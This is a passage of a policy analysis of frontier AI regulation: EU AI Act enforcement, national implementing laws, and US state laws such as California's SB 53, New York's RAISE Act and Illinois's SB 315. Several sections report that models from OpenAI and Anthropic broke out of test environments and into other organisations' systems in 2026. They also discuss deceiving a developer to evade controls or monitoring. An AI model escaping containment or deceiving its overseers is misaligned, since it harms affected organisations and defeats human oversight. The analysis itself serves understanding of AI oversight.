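The Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it if the developer's answers are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the evaluators' access can include the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and it can match or exceed the access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer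 to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, since a developer that could watch the tests could prepare the model for the next round.

Under the regulation's rules on the experts' independence, the Commission must look at any contracts an expert has had with model developers over at least the previous 12 months. These rules might be hard to apply, since many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked with the companies that make them.

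Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, mitigate a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls these requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine. If there is a risk of serious damage and a developer appears at first sight to have infringed the Act, the Commission can issue an interim order to keep the model off the market before formal proceedings begin.

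Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million. The breach must be intentional or negligent, and the grounds include failing to answer a request for information and refusing access for an evaluation.

The fine may not be the greatest threat. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, said in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that he expected corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year. He thought having to stop using a system until it complied could hurt more than a single fine. This seems plausible for a frontier model, which may earn most of its revenue in the months before a competitor releases something better.

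Others can report breaches to the Commission. The same article describes an anonymous channel for employees, contractors and others with inside knowledge of a developer, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. The AI Office's general complaints tool, however, does not accept complaints about the duties in Articles 53 to 55, so a member of the public who suspects that Model A is unsafe cannot use it to complain.

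### Enforcement up to 4 December 2026

The Commission sent its first requests for information within weeks of gaining its new powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm acts as the EU representative for model developers, so he may have seen the requests himself.

One set of the Commission's questions covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed the requests in an interview but did not name the recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), she said the Commission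 had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

The requests seem to have been binding, even though Mätzler reports that they were headed "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that companies need not answer "simple" requests about AI systems, the finished products built on models, although a misleading answer can lead to a fine. But Article 91, which covers models, requires that the developer "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so.

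The larger test came in summer 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, said the Commission was already in talks with both companies on 31 July, two days before its powers began. Both handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

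The European Commission later confirmed the names. In *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, it said it had asked the two companies to list every case in which a model had breached containment and state whether any had affected the EU. They also had to explain how they had since changed their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. Members of the scientific panel contributed questions.

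By 4 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against any developer of a general-purpose model or fined one under the Act. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who expected proceedings against both companies in December or possibly January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

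A fine before the end of the year is close to impossible. The Commission must first send a company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response. Even if it had sent findings on 4 December, the company could have taken until 25 December to reply, and the Commission would still have had to consider the reply and reach a decision. The Commission also has no legal reason to hurry, because the implementing regulation (full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*) gives it five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach continues, from when it ends.

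Limited staffing and American objections could also explain a slow start. Only about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety shortly before the powers began, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The leading developers are mostly American, and Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to "set the tone for years".

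The main rule does not require a fine, but a test that required a completed punishment would exclude France, Germany and Italy, at least for 2026.

### Models that have not reached the market

OpenAI and Anthropic have a serious legal argument that the Act does not cover the testing incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which appears in Springlex's *Article 51 Classification of general-purpose AI models*, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2 similarly excludes research, testing and development before a model's release. Constantin reports that some lawyers agree with this argument.

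A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This is a reasonable aim for a safety law, but it is hard to find in the Act's text. A company places a model on the market by supplying it commercially, which it does not do when the model breaks into someone's servers.

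Bloomberg's sources suggest instead that the incidents could show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument looks stronger because Article 55 explicitly covers risks from a model's development, so it must impose some obligations before release, at least for a model that the developer then puts on the market. If a model involved in the incidents was already on sale in the EU, the exemption would protect its developer even less.

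The hacks happened before 2 August 2026, while the duties applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The companies could also argue, therefore, that the Commission cannot punish them for conduct from that period. The Commission could avoid much of this argument by focusing on failures that continued into August or later, such as a risk assessment that a company never corrected. Only the EU's courts can settle either point, and they will not do so in 2026.

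It is less clear how the Act applies to a model that never reaches the market. Suppose the California company decides not to sell Model A and uses it only to write code and design its successor. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law, says the rules should not apply to a developer's internal use of its own model if that use is not essential to providing a product or service to others and does not affect the rights of people in the EU. If the company used Model A to run a service for European customers, it could come under the Act without selling access to the model. If it used Model A only for research in California, it probably would not, even if the model were capable enough to be dangerous if stolen or out of control.

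The Act leaves a gap while a developer keeps a model to itself. The gap is limited because developers need revenue to pay for training runs, so they usually sell the model or a descendant of it before long. The duties then also cover risks that arose during development, and signatories of the Code have to carry out some evaluations while development is still under way. The gap matters more the longer a company keeps its best model to itself. The Act still counts as binding regulation for this question, because a developer that sells a frontier model to customers in Paris, Berlin or Rome must comply with Article 55.

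## Does the EU AI Act count for France, Germany and Italy separately?

The AI Act binds developers in France, Germany and Italy because it is an EU regulation. Article 288 of the *Consolidated Version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2012) describes a regulation as "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". When the California company from the earlier examples sells Model A in Paris, Berlin and Rome, it therefore has the same duties in all three cities, although no French, German or Italian statute imposes them. EU Monitor compares a regulation's effect to that of national legislation and notes that the regulation prevails if the two conflict.

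A directive, another common type of EU law, instead sets a goal, and each member state passes its own law to reach it. The EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers gave member states until December 2021, but Germany didn't pass its law until May 2023, so employees of private companies there had to wait for much of the protection. If the AI Act were a directive, the count would depend on whether each of the three parliaments had passed its own frontier law.

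In *Variola*, a 1973 case about Italian import charges, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that a regulation applies without any national measure to bring it into domestic law. It also ruled that member states must not hide a regulation's European origin by presenting it as their own law. Copying Article 55 into a French statute would therefore be unnecessary and might breach EU law.

Some EU regulations do not apply in every member state because certain states have opt-outs, according to EUR-Lex's *European Union regulations*. The AI Act has limited opt-outs for Ireland and Denmark, which concern police and judicial work, but none for France, Germany or Italy.

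### Who supervises the developers

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the chapter on general-purpose models, and the Commission does this through its AI Office. National authorities supervise most AI systems.

Suppose a company in Munich builds a recruitment tool on Model A, whose developer is in California. The German authority checks whether the tool meets the rules for high-risk AI, once those rules apply, while the AI Office checks whether the developer has assessed and limited the model's systemic risks. If the developer withholds information about the model that the German authority needs to finish its investigation, the authority can ask the AI Office to get it but cannot fine the developer for breaching Article 55.

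Member states still have some part in enforcement. If the Commission fined the Paris company and the company did not pay, the Commission would have to collect the money under French civil procedure. The AI Act is also on the list of EU laws that consumer organisations can enforce through collective actions in national courts. It is unclear how useful this would be against a frontier developer, because the organisations would have to show that a breach of the Act harmed consumers, and many of the risks in Article 55 are to the public at large.

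### What the national AI laws add

According to a German government bill published by the Deutscher Bundestag, each member state had to name at least two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems that are on sale or in use, and a notifying authority oversees the private bodies that certify some high-risk systems.

Germany missed the deadline by almost a year. When the Bundestag was about to vote on 11 June 2026, the digital industry association Bitkom welcomed the bill in *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), mainly because companies would finally know which authority was responsible for what. The final law, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), appeared in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the federal law gazette, on 28 July and came into force the next day.

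The German act covers AI systems and imposes no safety duties on the developers of general-purpose models. It makes the Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates telecoms and energy networks, the main market surveillance authority, and puts the financial regulator BaFin in charge of AI in regulated financial services. A separate three-member chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur supervises sensitive uses such as policing, border control and the courts. The act also creates fines of up to €50,000 for breaches such as failing to give an authority requested documents. These are in addition to the much larger fines under the AI Act.

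When Germany's implementing act came into force, frontier developers' duties had already applied there for almost a year, and they did not change. If a country counted only after passing its implementing law, Germany would have joined the count on 29 July 2026 even though no developer had to do anything new to its models.

One provision of the German act does affect people who work on frontier models. It extends Germany's whistleblower statute to breaches of the AI Act, and its wording is not limited to AI systems. An engineer in Berlin who reports that her employer skipped the evaluations required by Article 55 should therefore be able to claim protection if she meets the statute's other conditions. This may help the AI Office find out about breaches, but it does not change how a developer must test a model.

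Anyone can complain to Germany's Bundesnetzagentur about a breach of the AI Act, but the German act provides for forwarding complaints only to other German authorities, and none of them can enforce the duties on general-purpose models.

Italy acted earlier and more broadly. Its Law 132/2025, which took effect on 10 October 2025, sets principles for AI and covers subjects from healthcare to copyright. Article 3 of the official text, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), calls for cybersecurity throughout the life of general-purpose models and for specific security controls that make them resilient to tampering. Someone who read only that article might conclude that Italy had its own frontier law.

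However, another paragraph of the same article states that the law creates no obligations beyond those in the AI Act for AI systems or general-purpose models. The security provision might influence how an Italian court or agency interprets an existing duty, but it would be hard to use to impose a new one. The law makes Italy's cybersecurity agency, ACN, the market surveillance authority and its digital agency, AgID, the notifying authority.

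Law 132/2025 also required the government to write more detailed rules, called legislative decrees, within 12 months. One set was to cover the data, algorithms and mathematical methods used to train AI, which could affect frontier developers. But the law bars these decrees from adding obligations in areas the AI Act already covers, so Italy could not use them to regulate systemic risk more strictly than the Act does.

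In June 2026, the Italian government gave preliminary approval to two other draft decrees. One, the *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (Senato della Repubblica, 2026), covers police use of AI and civil and criminal liability, and went to the Senate on 24 June. The other covers the powers of the national authorities and AI training, and went to the Senate on 3 July (Senato della Repubblica, 2026). Both were then awaiting the opinions of parliamentary committees. Lavori Pubblici's *IA, il Governo vara le regole attuative* describes them as completing the AI Act in the areas left to member states, without setting up alternative rules.

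The liability draft comes closest to a new Italian duty on developers. According to Punto Informatico's *Legge italiana sull'AI*, it would make it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to omit safety measures from high-risk AI systems or alter how they work, where this endangers people's lives or the security of the state. In NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, in arrivo un nuovo reato*, justice minister Carlo Nordio described the offence more broadly, as covering dangerous failures to secure AI systems in general. On either description, the crime would not depend on how capable a model is or how much compute went into it. It might apply to a frontier developer whose model ended up controlling a power station, but equally to the maker of a much simpler system doing the same job. The offence therefore fails the target test, even if the decree is in force by 31 December.

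Italy has also made it a crime to copy text or data from online works in breach of the copyright rules on data mining, including with AI. A frontier developer could be prosecuted under this law over its training data, but the law does not address severe risks.

In France, the economy ministry published a plan for the national authorities in September 2025. It made the consumer protection and anti-fraud agency, the DGCCRF, their coordinator and divided supervision of AI systems among existing regulators, including the data protection authority, CNIL. The plan needed legislation to give the authorities their powers. Like the German act, the plan concerned the supervision of AI systems, so a frontier developer in Paris has the same duties whether or not that legislation passes.

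These national measures add so little because the AI Act is meant to create a single set of rules for the EU market. According to its first recital, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless it allows them to. The recital mentions systems rather than models, so there is some room to argue that it doesn't cover models, but a French law with its own testing rules for frontier models would probably be challenged in court.

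### Attempts to weaken the duties

In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed codes of conduct, initially without penalties, instead of binding duties for developers of foundation models, an earlier name for much the same category as general-purpose models. The proposal seriously threatened the Act's chapter on general-purpose models because the three countries have almost half of the EU's population and, with one more member state, could have blocked the whole Act in the Council. The agreement reached that December still included binding duties, although its lighter treatment of models below the systemic-risk threshold partly met the three countries' position.

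France and Germany's main public effort on the AI Act in 2025 concerned the rules for high-risk AI rather than those for general-purpose models. At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin that November, they called for a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules. They largely got this in the Digital Omnibus, which did not delay the duties on general-purpose models.

None of the three governments can suspend the Act's duties on its own. To exempt a German developer, the German government would have to get the EU to amend the Act.

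### Three countries, one jurisdiction or none

The case for counting France, Germany and Italy separately is that the Act is binding in each of them. People usually talk about EU regulations this way. Under a 2004 regulation, for example, airlines owe passengers compensation for long delays and cancelled flights. Someone who asked whether Italy has such a law would expect the answer to be yes, even though the EU adopted it.

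International comparisons of data protection law also list EU members separately. UN Trade and Development does so in its worldwide survey, and the law firm DLA Piper has separate entries for France, Germany and Italy in its online guide. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies directly in all three, as the AI Act does.

The comparison with the GDPR is weaker than it looks, though, because under the AI Act frontier developers face the same duties and the same regulator in all three countries. The GDPR is enforced by national regulators, such as France's CNIL, which can investigate and fine companies, and all three countries also have their own data protection statutes. Lawyers need a separate entry for each country partly because these details differ.

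Merger control is a closer match on enforcement, and it supports counting the EU as one jurisdiction, because companies planning a large enough merger notify the Commission and normally don't have to notify the French, German and Italian authorities as well. International organisations differ in how they count the EU. When the EU votes in the World Trade Organization, it has as many votes as it has member states, but its ratification of the Council of Europe's AI convention counts as one.

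The EU AI Act should count separately for France, Germany and Italy because the question is how many of the seven G7 countries have binding rules. Counting the EU once makes sense for a lawyer planning filings, or for someone who wants to know how many legislatures have independently decided to regulate frontier models. But to be consistent, a single count would also have to merge the three countries in the total, leaving five jurisdictions. Reaching four would then require rules in three of the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, a much harder test than the original question.

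The argument for counting none of the three is that no national parliament wrote the duties. This has some merit if "having" a law means that a country's own legislature chose it and can repeal it. But the French, German and Italian parliaments all approved the treaties that give EU regulations their force, and all three governments backed the AI Act when member states endorsed the final text in February 2024. An EU country could also hardly meet this condition, because *Variola* discourages it from re-enacting the Act, and the Act itself limits what it may add. Italy would fail it even though it has both a national AI statute and an enforceable duty on frontier developers, only because the duty is in a different document.

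France, Germany and Italy therefore count as three countries under the main rule, which accepts any law that applies throughout a country. But they all depend on one law, so they are not independent evidence that governments are turning to regulation, and a single EU amendment could reduce the count from three to zero. That risk hardly affects a forecast about 31 December 2026, since even the unusually quick Digital Omnibus took seven months to adopt, though it matters for a forecast about 2030.

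## What do US state laws require of frontier developers?

Four American states have enacted rules specifically for frontier developers. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required them to report serious safety incidents and the largest to also publish and follow a safety framework. Connecticut has protected whistleblowers at frontier companies since October 2026. New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, one day after this question's deadline.

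The New York and Illinois laws share much of California's wording, so SB 53 explains a good deal of both.

### Who SB 53 covers

SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, or who has started training one and intends to use that much computation. AGORA's copy of the text defines a foundation model as one that learns from a broad set of data, produces general output and can adapt to many kinds of task.

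SB 53 therefore covers the California company from the day it starts training Model A, while the Paris company's Model B is below the threshold. But SB 53 also counts compute that a developer uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to an existing model. If the Paris company used 6 × 10^25 FLOP on such changes to Model B, the total would rise from 5 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 and the company would become a frontier developer. The definition doesn't depend on where a developer is based, though California would need some connection with the company to enforce the law against it.

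The definition of a frontier developer refers to the computation that the developer itself has used or intends to use. A start-up that used 10^23 FLOP to adapt another company's frontier model therefore probably wouldn't qualify, even if its product were as capable as the original.

The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a large technology company cannot avoid these duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but nothing to sell would not have these duties. If Model A's developer had revenue of $2 billion last year, it would be a large frontier developer.

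### Frameworks and transparency reports

SB 53 is mainly about "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes falls in a company's share price and information that anyone could find elsewhere.

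A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that sets out its protocols for assessing and limiting these risks. Among other things, the framework must explain how the company decides which capabilities would make a model dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also explain how the company reviews its assessments before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house.

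For example, the developer of Model A might write in its framework that it will test whether the model can take over a simulated corporate network without help, and that it will release the full version only to vetted security firms if the model succeeds. SB 53 does not require that particular test or limit, but the developer must keep to both once they are in its framework.

The company must review the framework at least once a year. It can change the framework at any time, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

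A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A small developer's report needs only basic product information, including the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

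SB 53 also covers models that a developer uses only internally, the area where the EU AI Act is weakest. If the California company never sold Model A and used it only to design a successor, it would not have to publish a transparency report, because it would not have released the model. But its framework would still have to cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that Model A evades human oversight. The company would also have to send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

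Frontier developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and large developers must not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement that is reasonable and made in good faith does not break these rules, even if it turns out to be wrong.

### Incidents, whistleblowers and penalties

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. SB 53 recognises four kinds of incident:

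- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury results.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

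These definitions leave out many incidents. In the earlier example of the hospital supplier, Model A's developer learns of a harmless break-in on 3 March, and the EU's Code of Practice gives signatories until 8 March to report it. In California, the deadline would be 18 March, and the developer might not have to report the break-in at all, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. It would have to report only if Model A had also deceived the developer to get around its controls.

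The gap in reporting requirements is even clearer for stolen weights. If a foreign intelligence service copied Model A's weights, SB 53 would not require a report until the theft caused a death or injury. The best time to warn the authorities would probably be before then.

Whistleblowers may reveal some of these cases. SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not stop them from telling the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of SB 53, and may not punish them for doing so. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the information shows such a danger or breach.

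If an employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send whoever files a report monthly updates on the investigation. These provisions would not cover an engineer who works on Model A's chat interface and discovers a hidden test failure, though California's general whistleblower law might protect her.

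Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large developer risks a penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The penalty section names only large developers, so a smaller company that concealed an incident would break the law without risking this penalty. Its employees could still sue it for retaliation.

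SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than five hours' revenue for a company with $2 billion in annual revenue. The AI Act's maximum fine for the same company would be about $60 million. However, SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation, so the Attorney General might argue that a company that skipped five promised tests committed five violations. SB 53 also does not give any authority the power to order a dangerous model off the market.

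### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally a rather different law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that she had opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53, and that legislators then negotiated some stronger provisions back in. Hochul signed the resulting amendments on 27 March 2026.

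The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definitions of frontier model, large developer, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. It therefore excludes Model B but covers Model A if someone develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in New York.

New York and California have nearly identical requirements for frameworks and transparency reports. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical, but New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California asks how it "approaches" them, so a vague framework might be slightly harder to defend in New York.

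The incident deadline differs much more. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. If the hospital break-in counted as a critical safety incident, the report would be due on 6 March instead of 18 March.

New York's Act also creates an office for frontier AI within the state's Department of Financial Services. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with this office and paying a share of the office's costs. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) lists this requirement as taking effect on 1 January 2027, like the rest of the Act.

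The disclosure statement is mainly meant to identify the company, its major owners and the people officials can contact. It differs from a licence application in that the Act gives the office no safety grounds for refusing it. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

The office's power to make rules may matter more. The office can add reporting and publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency, without New York passing another statute. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the main duties and up to $3 million for each later one. Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

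### Illinois and independent audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first state law to require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification, because earlier laws relied mostly on documents developers wrote about themselves.

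Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect in two stages. From 1 January 2027, frontier developers must publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and respect whistleblower protections. Large developers must also file disclosure statements like New York's, but renew them every year rather than every two. The requirements for a framework and an annual audit begin on 1 January 2028. This means that in 2027 Illinois will require large developers to summarise assessments carried out under a framework it does not yet require, though they should already have one because California requires it.

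In 2028, the developer of Model A must hire an auditor with access to technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises.

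The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency. If the auditor finds a material deviation, it must explain the deviation and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

Suppose the company's framework promises that outside experts will test every model for biological risks, but the company tested Model A only in-house. An auditor should catch this, but a reader of the transparency report might not. If the framework had promised only in-house tests, the auditor could find that the company had complied fully. The audit checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, so the company could pass even if Model A is dangerous.

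The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do for financial audits, so an auditor who wants to be rehired may be reluctant to report problems. State officials may learn little more than the public, because the Act entitles them to a copy "with redactions". Another section exempts unredacted reports that officials hold from public access, so the legislature evidently expected them to have some, but the Act does not clearly state when they can demand one.

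The maximum penalties are the same as New York's, and they also apply to a large developer that fails to have an audit.

### Connecticut's whistleblower rules

Connecticut enacted SB 5 on 27 May 2026. The frontier section of the law, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), only protects whistleblowers. This is much narrower than the phrase "frontier model governance" suggests, which Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law* (2026) lists among the law's subjects, alongside companion chatbots and the use of AI in employment decisions.

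Since 1 October 2026, frontier developers doing business in Connecticut may not have a policy or contract that lets them punish employees for whistleblowing protected by the state's general law. They also may not let managers punish safety staff who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must set up an anonymous internal reporting channel by 1 January 2027. The maximum penalty is only $1,000 per violation, though the Attorney General can ask a court to order a company to change its behaviour.

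Connecticut's law leaves out a model's escape from human control as a separate cause of disaster in its definition of catastrophic risk. It also defines a cyberattack as unauthorised access that impairs data or systems. An employee who reported that a model had broken into a network without impairing anything might therefore find it harder to use the protection for safety staff in Connecticut than in California.

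The Connecticut section does not require developers to assess their models or report incidents to the state, so it would fail the main rule's content test even if it were a national law.

### California's new auditing laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom approved two laws on auditing on 9 September 2026: SB 813, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and AB 1405, according to CIO Dive.

SB 813 allows the state to designate "independent verification organisations" to assess AI models and systems. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls this a "voluntary flexible framework" that takes effect on 1 January. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill distinguished audits of whether a model complied with state law from assessments against an "advanced safety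 standard". Such an assessment could be more useful than an audit of the developer's own framework, because someone other than the developer would have decided what counts as safe enough.

AB 1405 regulates auditors. It creates a state registry for them, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

SB 813 does not require Model A's developer to hire a verification organisation. But if the company promised in its framework that such an organisation would assess every new model, it would have to keep that promise or risk a penalty under SB 53. The two new laws could also increase the supply of qualified auditors before Illinois requires developers to hire them in 2028.

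### The four states compared

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | Connecticut, SB 5 (frontier section) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California | Same as California | More than 10^26 FLOP; anonymous channel only above $500 million |
| Main duties | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports, disclosure statement | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports, disclosure statement, whistleblower protection, annual audit | Whistleblower protection |
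| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | None |
| Maximum penalty for main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1,000 per violation |
| Enacted | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 | 27 May 2026 |
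| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | 1 October 2026; anonymous channel by 1 January 2027 |

Levi and colleagues see the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork of state rules, while DLA Piper (2026) sees the state laws as an emerging "de facto national standard" for transparency by frontier developers. DLA Piper's description fits the most capable models better, because the developer of Model A could write one framework for California, New York and Illinois. It could also meet all three incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 hours when lives are at risk.

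California and New York may also let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard, though New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its whole Act, but only if that standard also required independent audits.

### SB 53 and the break-ins of 2026

SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Outsiders can't easily follow how California applies the law in such a case, because incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks are exempt from the state's public records law. The OES need not produce annual reports on incidents until 1 January 2027, and these will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. The Attorney General's annual reports on whistleblowing start on the same date. However,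 California can impose a penalty only through a civil action, which would normally become public.

SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. OpenAI would have had to report it only if it hurt someone, caused more than $1 billion of damage, or involved a frontier model deceiving OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring.

OpenAI could argue that getting through a network restriction is not deception, and that the models were in a cybersecurity test meant to elicit hacking. The Attorney General could reply that the test was meant to elicit attacks on practice targets, not OpenAI's own controls, and that SB 53 lists escaping a developer's control as one of the routes to catastrophe. OpenAI's argument about the test seems weak. Its argument about deception is stronger, since a model can break through a barrier without misleading anyone, but whether it holds would depend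 on what the models did to hide their activity.

The Attorney General may find it easier to penalise OpenAI for breaking its own framework, which has to cover internal use. If the company had promised to isolate models during dangerous tests, or to investigate warning signs within a certain time, and had not done so, it could face a penalty whether or not the break-in was a critical safety incident. The same would be true of Anthropic, whose models also broke into other organisations' systems.

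The Governor of California (2025) described the reporting system as open to both companies and the public, so Hugging Face could have used it too. The OES must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review others.

### Rules that developers write themselves

The main criticism of these laws is that they mostly require developers to publish and follow their own rules. Route Fifty reported that SB 53 changed significantly at the urging of powerful AI developers before it became law. The California legislature described its intent as creating "more transparency" and acknowledged that safety would partly depend on developers taking due care.

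A law that punishes companies for breaking their safety promises may encourage them to make weaker ones. For example, the framework for Model A could commit the company not to release a model if an outside laboratory finds that it doubles a novice's chance of making a listed pathogen. That promise could prevent a disaster, but it is easy to break and therefore easy to punish. A cautious lawyer would instead recommend a promise to take biological risks seriously and apply appropriate safeguards, which is hard to break because it commits the company to almost nothing.

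A company can also avoid violating its framework by weakening it first. Suppose the outside laboratory finds that Model A is too dangerous under the first framework. The company could revise the framework, release the model the next day and publish the revision four weeks later. A court might decide that the published version still applied in the meantime, but SB 53 does not settle this. Even if the published version did apply, the company would only have to publish the new one before the release.

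Defenders of the laws can reply that a company can be punished for breaking its published framework, but not for breaking the promises that companies made in Seoul. A company that also hides the failure risks a second penalty for misleading the public. A finding that a company broke its own safety rules might also help people who sue it after an accident.

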